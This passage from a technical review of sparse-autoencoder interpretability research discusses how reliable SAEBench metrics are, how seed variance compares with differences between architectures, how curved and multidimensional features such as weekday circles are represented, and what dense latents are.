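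In the first version of the frozen-component paper, Korznikov and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion than their controls supported. Their abstract said that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised abstract, they conclude only that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and they now describe the paper as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. Heap and colleagues also distinguish between criticizing evaluation methods and judging SAEs, and say that SAEs may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones.

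The revised paper still contains the stronger conclusion in one place. TopK had recovered nearly all the features in the easier of the two synthetic experiments, but on Gemma-2-2B its frozen controls scored close to the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success does not carry over to real networks. But if these metrics cannot detect whether an SAE has found real features, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

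There is good evidence that SAEs adapt to the activations and pick up structure that networks acquire in training. Trained dictionaries reconstructed activations better than the frozen controls in every comparison. SAEs on trained chess and Othello models recovered far more of the board than SAEs on random ones, and far fewer latents recurred across seeds when GPT-2 had random weights than when it was trained. These results do not show that individual latents match the network's own features, since SAEs in the synthetic experiments reconstructed well while missing most of the true features.

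A direct check requires known features, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits these measures on synthetic data and includes randomised SAEs. For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each metric separately. Each control took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU and needs no labels beyond those the metrics already use. The meaning of a gap depends on the control. Beating the Frozen Decoder shows that learning the dictionary helped, while a tie with the Soft-Frozen Decoder may only mean that a partly learned dictionary was good enough for the test.

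## Whether architecture matters more than seeds and settings

Developers usually argue for a new SAE design by showing that it scores higher than older ones. The 2019 experiments showed that such comparisons between VAEs were unreliable, because changing the seed could change a score as much as changing the method. With SAEs, the standard scores can also change when researchers test the same SAE twice.

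### How the 2019 percentages work

Locatello and colleagues sorted the models trained on each dataset into groups and used each group's average to predict its members' scores. A grouping explains this share of the variance:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \big(y_i-\bar y_{g(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(y_i-\bar y\big)^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$, $\bar y_{g(i)}$ is the average score in its group, and $\bar y$ is the average score of all models. Grouping by method gave the 37%, and grouping by both method and regularisation strength gave the 59%, so including strength added 22 percentage points.

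The share of variance explained by method and regularization strength together varied even more across datasets than the share explained by method alone. For the same disentanglement score, it was 4% on Cars3D and 93% on the version of dSprites with *The Scream* in the background. Chance accounts for little of this range, since random scores would give an $R^2$ of about 2% with 1,800 models per dataset in 36 groups.

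For SAEs, the method is a design such as TopK or Matryoshka, and the settings include L0 and the number of latents. A fair comparison also has to separate the effect of the training seed from noise in the test.

### Scoring one autoencoder five times

To measure the noise in the SAEBench tests, Chanin ran them five times on a public JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Only the tests' random choices, such as which latents or texts to sample, changed between runs.

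Chanin used the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for the gap to be reliable when each SAE is scored once. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. Multiplying this by 2.78, the usual factor for 95% confidence when $s$ comes from five measurements, gives a threshold of about $3.93\,s$.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
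|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

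The most precise test is sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. RAVEL's two component scores are noisy, but its combined score is also precise because runs that do better at making the intended change tend to do worse at leaving other facts alone. When TPP removes only ten latents, its average score is 0.025, which is smaller than the difference needed to tell two SAEs apart.

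These thresholds matter for published comparisons. For example, in the experiments with frozen components, trained SAEs beat the Frozen Decoder by 0.03 on one-latent probing. A gap that small would mean little in a single comparison, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A precise test can still miss an important flaw in an SAE. Chanin shuffled the dictionary vectors of another public SAE, so that each latent activated on the same texts as before but added a different latent's vector to the reconstruction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation gave almost the same scores, because they use only the encoder's output. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and the SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero. The probing tests are therefore good for comparing encoders but cannot detect a wrong dictionary.

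SCR and TPP scores can fall while an SAE improves on other measures. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at regular checkpoints. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training progressed, while reconstruction and probing improved. With the standard ten removed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

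Chanin takes the decline as a clear sign that the metrics are faulty, but the decline could also be real, because longer training might spread a concept over more latents. Still, a test on synthetic data with known features supports Chanin's conclusion. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, using five designs at seven L0 values each, and ranked them by how closely their dictionaries matched the true features. If a metric measures quality, it should rank the SAEs in a similar order.

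Sparse probing did fairly well when a single latent had to detect a single feature. Its rank correlation with true recovery was 0.70, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. TPP with ten latents had a correlation of −0.03. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the higher setting. Even with ten latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

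Sparse probing also misses some differences between SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between their dictionaries and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Because the probe's threshold is adjustable, it also does not penalise a latent for activating weakly on many inputs that lack the feature. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not check them in this way.

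Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. SAEBench relied on both, so this also weakens some earlier evidence that one design is better than another.

### Variants of a single design

Developers often compare small changes to one design. To see whether SAEBench can detect such changes, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each with three seeds. Every SAE had 32,768 latents, with 100 active at a time, and was trained on 300 million tokens. At each step, the training procedure drew sizes for the smaller, nested sets of latents, and the variants differed only in how many sizes it drew, from one to four.

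Chanin scored nine checkpoints of each run and split the variance of every metric into three parts. If $x_{v,s,t}$ is the score for variant $v$, seed $s$ and checkpoint $t$, the parts are

$$V_{\text{variant}}=\operatorname{Var}_v\big(\overline{x}_{v}\big),\qquad V_{\text{seed}}=\operatorname{mean}_v \operatorname{Var}_s\big(\overline{x}_{v,s}\big),\qquad V_{\text{checkpoint}}=\operatorname{mean}_{v,s}\operatorname{Var}_t\big(x_{v,s,t}\big),$$

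where a bar means an average over the indices left out. The table gives each part as a share of their sum.

| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
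| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

In a simulation with random scores, the variant's share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. The actual share exceeded 0.20 for only seven of the 34 metrics. Three measure reconstruction, and a fourth is the proportion of latents that ever activate. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score.

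RAVEL's place on this list is doubtful. The simulation treated all 108 scores as independent, but the nine checkpoints of a run share a seed, and for RAVEL the seed mattered as much as the variant. If each run's average is treated as one measurement, a difference this large between variants would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test can also miss real differences because, as Chanin points out, the checkpoint part includes steady progress during training. TPP with 500 latents had a variant share of only 0.05, yet it ranked the four variants almost identically under every seed. This score falls as training progresses, so its consistency does not make it a good measure of quality.

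On nine of the 34 metrics, including one-latent sparse probing and SCR with ten latents, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. Chanin acknowledges that this is not statistically unusual. If the best of the four variants were random for each seed, a metric would have a 38% chance of producing three different winners, so about 13 of the 34 would do so.

Even the metrics that reliably separate the variants rank different ones best. The variant with one smaller set had the best reconstruction under every seed, probably because each additional set constrains the dictionary further. On sae-probes with five latents, the variant with two smaller sets did best under every seed.

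Explained variance can also be misleading. In the middle layers of several language models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations lies along a single direction, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). An SAE can score high by reconstructing that direction well. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Chanin's SAEs may be less affected because their training data excluded special tokens, where extreme activations often occur.

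### Comparing the shares with 2019

Across the 28 metrics that do not measure reconstruction, prediction loss or live latents, the published shares of variance average 11% for the variant, 30% for the seed and 59% for the checkpoint. The variant's 11% is about what chance alone would produce. With only three seeds per variant, random variation between seeds makes the variant averages differ too, with about a third of the variance between seeds.

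The closest 2019 counterpart to this 11% is the 22 points for regularisation strength, not the 37% for methods, because the four Matryoshka variants are settings of one design. But Locatello and colleagues deliberately chose a wide range of strengths, whereas Chanin compared similar variants, and a wider range would have raised the variant's share. Locatello and colleagues also analysed only finished models, so their results included no variance between checkpoints, and they used 50 seeds per setting instead of three. They scored every model against known factors, while most SAE metrics use a few labelled concepts or none.

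The practical lesson is similar, however. If someone trains each SAE variant once and compares scores on one-latent sparse probing, the differences will mostly come from the seeds.

### Differences between families of designs

The designs compared in SAEBench differ more from one another. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, covering seven designs, three dictionary sizes and target L0 values from 20 to 640. The SAEs were all trained on the same data in the same order. These choices make 252 combinations, so the set is too small to include several seeds for each.

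At L0 values between about 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on reconstruction. The original ReLU design did worse than the others at preserving the language model's predictions and on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP.

Matryoshka still leads on absorption, RAVEL and probing if we leave out SCR and TPP. Its advantage on absorption is the most convincing, at 30–40% over designs without nested dictionaries, though nested dictionaries are designed to reduce absorption. On the companion website, Karvonen and colleagues describe Matryoshka as only "near best" on probing. They also warn that its advantages are clearest with 65,000 latents and may disappear in smaller dictionaries. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M.

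Chanin's BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs were also easier to tell apart than the four Matryoshka variants. On sae-probes, the differences between the SAEs' average scores were five to seven times as large as the fluctuations in each SAE's score between checkpoints, but for automated interpretation the ratio was only 1.8. Rankings of the SAEs were more consistent across metrics, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. But Chanin used only one seed per SAE. Two of the four SAEs also had twice as many active latents as the others, so the results mix the effects of family and sparsity.

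The best evidence that architectures differ more than seeds do comes from synthetic data. In the SynthSAEBench experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. For most architectures, variation between seeds was too small to see on their plots, while Matryoshka's lead in recovery was clear. The 2019 result for VAEs was the opposite, also on data with known ground truth.

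These scores average over thousands of latents, which may hide variation in individual ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tests ReLU and TopK SAEs on smaller synthetic datasets with ten seeds. The seed could substantially affect how well an SAE learned a concept, although the overall trends stayed the same. Its main plots show only the best seed for each configuration. That suits a paper about what SAEs can represent, but Locatello and colleagues warned that a good result from one lucky seed shows that a good model exists without helping a user find it.

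Larger departures from the usual design may bring larger gains. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduced BeFOND in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. It has no encoder and instead computes the code for each input in repeated steps. During these steps, a latent that already accounts for part of the activation weakens the evidence for other latents with overlapping vectors. In ordinary training, a rare feature's vector improves slowly because it gets few updates. BeFOND rescales the updates so that the vectors for rare and common features improve at about the same rate.

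On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND outperformed BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on sae-probes and RAVEL. With about 524,000 latents, it matched Gemma Scope SAEs on probing after roughly six million training tokens, while Google had used eight billion. Earlier attempts at multi-step encoding, such as Matching Pursuit, had mixed results, so BeFOND's new learning rule may matter as much as its repeated encoding steps.

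### Sparsity and dictionary size

The best design depends on L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that below an L0 of 100, the designs differed clearly in how well they preserved the language model's predictions, with BatchTopK best and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally well, except ReLU and p-annealing, a variant that gradually changes its sparsity penalty during training. Above 200, Matryoshka often lost its lead on the other tests, and large ReLU SAEs became the best at one-latent probing. A developer could therefore make either Matryoshka or ReLU look better by choosing the L0.

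No single L0 was best for every purpose. Sparser codes were often easier to interpret, while higher L0 values reduced absorption and improved reconstruction. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest above an L0 of 400, well outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise. That range partly conflicts with the synthetic experiments on wrong L0 values, which suggested that an L0 much below 200 was too sparse for the same model.

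Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretation for all the designs. They also increased absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs did worse on SCR as they grew. Undertraining could explain part of this, since every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens regardless of size. BeFOND kept improving on sae-probes and RAVEL as Vafaii and colleagues increased its dictionary from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the designs they compared it with mostly levelled off.

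The effects of method and settings are therefore hard to separate. The 2019 figure of 37% for methods came from averaging each method over its six strengths. A similar figure for SAEs would depend heavily on which L0 values and dictionary sizes the researchers included, because the ranking of some designs changes with them.

### Concepts that a design can and cannot isolate

Average scores may also miss an important difference between designs. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each activation function assumes a particular geometry of concepts, and that an SAE will miss concepts that don't fit it. The paper links this directly to the 2019 argument that a method's assumptions must match the data.

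The encoder computes $v_j=w_j\cdot x+b_j$ for each latent. ReLU and JumpReLU compare $v_j$ with a fixed threshold, so the activations that switch a latent on lie on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept's activations from all others.

With TopK, the boundary also depends on the other latents, because a latent is active only if its $v_j$ is among the $k$ largest. If the biases are zero, doubling $x$ doubles every $v_j$ and leaves their order unchanged, so TopK separates concepts by the direction of the activation, not its length. It also uses $k$ latents on every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

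Suppose a network represented three concepts as three strengths along a single direction. A ReLU latent that activated at the middle strength would also activate at the lowest or the highest. A TopK SAE without biases would activate the same latents for all three. In both cases, the strength of the latents could still distinguish the concepts, but no latent could activate only for the middle one.

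Concepts can also occupy different numbers of dimensions. Earlier work found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. A fixed $k$ cannot suit both kinds of concept, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU can activate more latents for one input than for another. BatchTopK, which the theory does not cover, should also have this flexibility because it fixes the total number of active latents per batch, not per input.

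Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data and on activations from real models, and found that SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. They also built a new design, SpaDE, that allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions. SpaDE found concepts that the other designs missed. This supports the theory, but a design made for a certain geometry should do well on examples chosen to have that geometry, and nobody knows how many of a language model's concepts have that geometry.

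The ranking of designs can also change with the data when every feature is a single direction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more than in their standard benchmark, the old L1 design matched the true dictionary best. So a ranking from one model or layer may not hold for another.

### What a 2019-style experiment would need

No published study of SAEs on language models appears to have tested many combinations of designs, settings and seeds, as the 2019 experiments did. SAEBench covers many designs and settings but doesn't repeat seeds. Chanin's Matryoshka experiment repeats seeds but uses only one design. SynthSAEBench repeats seeds and includes more than one design, but it uses synthetic activations.

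For a closer equivalent, researchers would train every design at several L0 values and dictionary sizes, with at least ten seeds for each combination and on more than one language model. Each seed should change the order of the training data as well as the starting weights. Researchers would need to score each SAE more than once to separate noise in the tests from differences between training runs. They would also need to report how the ranking of designs changes with L0 and dictionary size, since a single percentage for the method would hide those changes.

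A study of this size on SAEs would take a lot of compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs each took about three hours to train on one high-end GPU. Training 12,600 of them, the number of VAEs Locatello and colleagues trained for their 2019 paper, would take a little over four GPU-years. Using ten seeds instead of fifty would reduce that to less than one. Locatello and colleagues estimated that their experiments took about two and a half GPU-years on the slower hardware of the time.

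## Whether language-model activations are sparse and linear

Every SAE design rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors, so comparing designs cannot show whether activations really have that form. The superposition formula, $x=\sum_j a_j f_j$ with almost all the coefficients equal to zero, combines five claims that could be true or false separately:

- Concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations.
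- An activation is the sum of its concepts' contributions.
- Only a few concepts are active on any one input.
- Each concept needs only one direction.
- The coefficient $a_j$ measures how strongly the concept is present.

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for various combinations of these claims. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split it into two parts: representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and a model's internal states are sparse sums of these representations. They dispute only the first part. A concept that fills a plane contradicts the fourth claim, but it can still be added to other concepts as usual.

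### Directions and sums

Klindt and colleagues spell out what linearity requires. If $\Psi$ maps the concepts in an input to the network's activation, then

$$\Psi(c_1+c_2)=\Psi(c_1)+\Psi(c_2), \qquad \Psi(\alpha c)=\alpha\,\Psi(c).$$

The first equation is the claim about sums, and the second is the claim about strength. Klindt and colleagues tested the first on an image network. They added its activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with its activation for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the raw pixels gave no such match. The test was small and did not use a language model. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which ignores whether the sum has the right length.

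The evidence for language models is less direct but much broader. Linear probes recovered almost every piece's position from the chess and Othello models, and other researchers have used probes to read latitude, longitude and years of birth from language models. But a probe shows only that information is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-level scale and puts successful probes near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. Steering comes closer to meeting that requirement, since adding one latent's vector can change what a model writes about.

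The latents that Templeton and colleagues found are even better evidence. Their SAEs were trained only on text, yet some latents also responded to images of the concepts they responded to in text, and many responded to one concept in several languages. SAEs also find interpretable latents in transformers with random weights, but nothing in random weights would make a photograph of a bridge and the bridge's name share a direction. Templeton and colleagues chose the first four latents they examined for their straightforward meanings, so those four show that such directions exist but not how common they are.

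A linear probe can miss features that fit the superposition formula, in which activations are sums of features along directions. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single dimension stores two rarely active, nonnegative features as $h=f_1-f_2$. Setting negative values of $h$ to zero recovers $f_1$ almost perfectly, because the two features are seldom active together, but the best linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained.

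### Weekdays on a circle

A two-dimensional pattern could simply be two ordinary features seen together, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes this. They call a feature reducible if some rotation of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ in one of two ways:

- The parts are independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, in which some of the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional piece, such as a line, that the other inputs avoid. Dog breeds with a direction each would be an example.

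"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible multi-dimensional features by grouping SAE latents with similar dictionary vectors and plotting the activations reconstructed from each group alone. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. The larger Mistral 7B also had circles for days of the week and months.

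They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to an average value. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as replacing the entire activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have this geometry without being able to do the arithmetic.

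Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the circle is closer to seven separate states. Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between activations for late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

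Earlier work had reported that a model's output changes smoothly as one moves an activation around the circle. Gupta and colleagues saw this only when they intervened close to the output. When they intervened at layer 2, the output changed in steps, barely changing near each weekday and changing rapidly in between. Part of this pattern comes from the model having a separate output token for each day, but some of it remained after they excluded those tokens.

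Their results bring weekdays closer to what SAEs assume. On prompts such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed near one day's direction instead of falling between the two, but moved towards the centre, with an average radius 21–27% smaller than on unambiguous prompts. If each day formed a straight spoke from the centre, the seven spokes would even count as a mixture under the strict definition, because each lies on a line that the others avoid. One latent per day, with its strength reflecting confidence, would describe such spokes well. It would not explain the weekday arithmetic, which seems to depend on how the spokes are arranged, though Gupta and colleagues cite work in which a model had a circle but did not use it to calculate.

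Even here, strength is an imperfect measure of intensity. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted all seven weekday positions together, which spread activations for the same day over 0.65 of the circle's radius. Subtracting this common shift reduced the spread to 0.23. A weekday latent's strength could therefore change with the surrounding text even when the day stayed the same. Weekdays are also discrete, so these results may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour or temperature.

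### Rebuilding a circle from nonnegative latents

If a concept varies continuously and its values lie on the unit circle, $x=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, an SAE with nonnegative strengths can rebuild every point from four latents that point right, up, left and down. At $\theta=30^\circ$, the code is 0.87 of "right" and 0.5 of "up". If all four vectors are rotated by 20 degrees, every point can still be rebuilt exactly from at most two latents, and the average sparsity penalty is unchanged as long as all angles are equally common. The average loss is therefore the same for both dictionaries, even though a latent centred on Monday in one might be centred between Monday and Tuesday in the other.

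More latents make the code sparser by the L1 measure. With $m$ evenly spaced latents, neighbours are $\delta=2\pi/m$ apart. A point at angle $t$ from one latent and $\delta-t$ from the next has the exact code

$$\frac{\sin(\delta-t)}{\sin\delta}, \qquad \frac{\sin t}{\sin\delta},$$

and the sum of the two strengths averages $\tan(\delta/2)/(\delta/2)$ over the circle.

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Average L1 of the exact code | Lowest similarity to the nearest original latent after any rotation |
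|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Two latents are active in each case, but the L1 penalty falls towards 1 as the number of latents grows. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle. The SAEs covered it with narrower and narrower latents, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of them. With more than four latents, an ordinary one-step encoder can only approximate the exact activation strengths, but the reduction in the L1 penalty evidently outweighed the error.

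The last column is relevant to the disagreement between training runs. If researchers count latents as matching at a similarity of 0.7, any two of these evenly spaced circle dictionaries of the same size will match, however far one is rotated from the other. In three dimensions, three pairs of opposite vectors can rebuild any point, but a suitable rotation leaves every vector with a best match of only 0.67. In four dimensions, the best match can fall to 0.5 for all eight vectors. Concepts that fill three or more dimensions could therefore make latents fall below the usual 0.7 threshold even when both dictionaries are equally good.

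### Latents spent on curves

Covering a curve with many latents may use up capacity that the SAE needs for rare features. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i=N.$$

For a feature that is simply on or off, the loss $L_i$ drops once, when the feature gets its first latent. An SAE with $N$ latents then finds the $N$ most common features. For a curved feature, or feature manifold, $L_i$ may keep falling as $n_i^{-\beta}$. Michaud and colleagues assume that all features behave like this and that frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

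$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, $\alpha$ was 0.5, and $\beta$ was much smaller. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used almost all its other latents on the curved feature.

It is unclear whether real SAEs are in this regime. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. Michaud and colleagues speculate that $\alpha$ might match the exponents of language-model scaling laws, which are between 0.07 and 0.34. With those values, an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn about six to ten times as many features, a mild loss. They also estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5–0.7 from how latent frequencies fall in Gemma Scope SAEs. But the exponents they measured were −0.57 and −0.74. Their formula gives the exponent as $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative, which suggests the harmless regime.

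Michaud and colleagues consider another result more important. When the points varied in radius as well as angle, SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension. This is probably because of the encoder. A latent needs a high threshold to cover only a narrow arc, but with that threshold fixed, it switches on over a wider arc at a larger radius and may never switch on at a smaller one. Four latents with thresholds of zero work at any radius.

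The weekday circles in language models vary in radius, which may stop an SAE from covering them with many latents. Michaud and colleagues found this effect for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but a TopK encoder without biases chooses latents by direction alone, so a varying radius might not have the same effect on it.

If an SAE used hundreds of latents to represent one circle, neighbouring latents would have nearly parallel vectors. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they examined closely, the neighbours were all dead. This is some evidence that SAEs don't use many latents to represent low-dimensional curves, at least in that layer of Gemma.

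### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs trained on a language model actually represent curved concepts. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the curve, and the same group is active all along it.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and different latents are active at different points.
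- In dilution, many latents with overlapping stretches are active together, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

They prove that capture is possible when the reconstruction error is low, some $k$ dictionary vectors span the curve's $k$-dimensional subspace, and every pair of dictionary vectors has an absolute similarity below $1/(2k-1)$, which is one third for a curve in a plane. The proof assumes an ideal method for finding codes. Nonnegative latents have trouble meeting the similarity limit because they need at least three vectors to reach every point of a plane, and the opposite pairs in the four-latent example have an absolute similarity of 1.

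In synthetic data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, sparse autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents. They split the shapes into fragments when fewer latents were active and diluted them when more were.

Bhalla and colleagues then varied concepts such as age, temperature, colour and year within sentence templates and found smooth curves in the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five SAE designs at two dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, and kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curve, they added latents one at a time, choosing the most useful each time, and measured how much of the curve the group explained. The share explained levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the curve had dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these concepts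 across many latents. Some excess is unavoidable because the latents are nonnegative, but using a pair of opposite latents for each dimension would at most double the number needed.

Individual latents responded to limited ranges of a concept, much as a neuron in the visual cortex responds to a limited range of angles. On the curve for years, some latents were active on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat this split as fragmentation, but it may accurately describe the network, because people write years with digits and a model could well represent the last digit separately.

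Since no latent shows the whole curve, one must work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each latent was on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$), and fitted a model from statistical physics, the Ising model:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents. Latents that span a subspace together tend to have positive links, while latents that cover separate stretches have negative ones. In a test with three latents from each of three concepts, grouping by these links sorted the latents correctly, but grouping by similarity between dictionary vectors did not. This may help explain why Engels and colleagues, who relied on that similarity, found so few clear multidimensional features. The Ising method also found a concept nobody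 had been looking for, the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain why training with different seeds produces different dictionaries, since several sets of vectors can represent the same curve equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues found reproducible subspaces in GPT-2, which fits this explanation. But the shared subspace had far more dimensions than any of the known curves, so it would have to contain a great many curves or have another cause.

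### Latents that are active on many inputs

SAEs usually learn some latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens, which looks like a failure of the sparsity rule. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training creates these dense latents. The researchers took the dense latents of an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by their vectors from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents appeared as usual. If training produced dense latents whatever the data, the first new SAE should have learned them too.

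Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite vectors. Such pairs let nonnegative latents represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, and they match the two latents per dimension in the experiments of Michaud and colleagues. Some quantities are useful to a network at every token. Sun and colleagues found dense latents that tracked the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others that raised the probability of every next token starting with a certain letter. One pair helped control how confident the model's predictions were. Switching off one latent in this pair changed the spread of the output probabilities. The effect seemed to work through a normalisation step, and it shrank when the researchers froze that step.

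Another group of latents fits poorly with the idea that a direction has one meaning. In one text, a pair of these latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of such a pair, the model's continuation moved towards the topic linked to that latent in that text. They had a language model judge which latent's activating examples each continuation resembled more. For the pairs that responded best to steering, it rated the answer unclear in only 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. These directions may work like temporary labels for whatever the text is about, although Sun and colleagues cannot rule out a general meaning that people find hard to name.

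They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are blends of sparse features. The individual vectors may also be arbitrary, for the same reason as on the circle. When several quantities are active nearly all the time, many sets of vectors in their shared subspace reconstruct them equally well.

### Errors that larger dictionaries leave behind

If activations were sums of sparse features, larger dictionaries should gradually remove the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found instead that the error approached a constant above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied what this remaining error contains, using SAEs for two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B.

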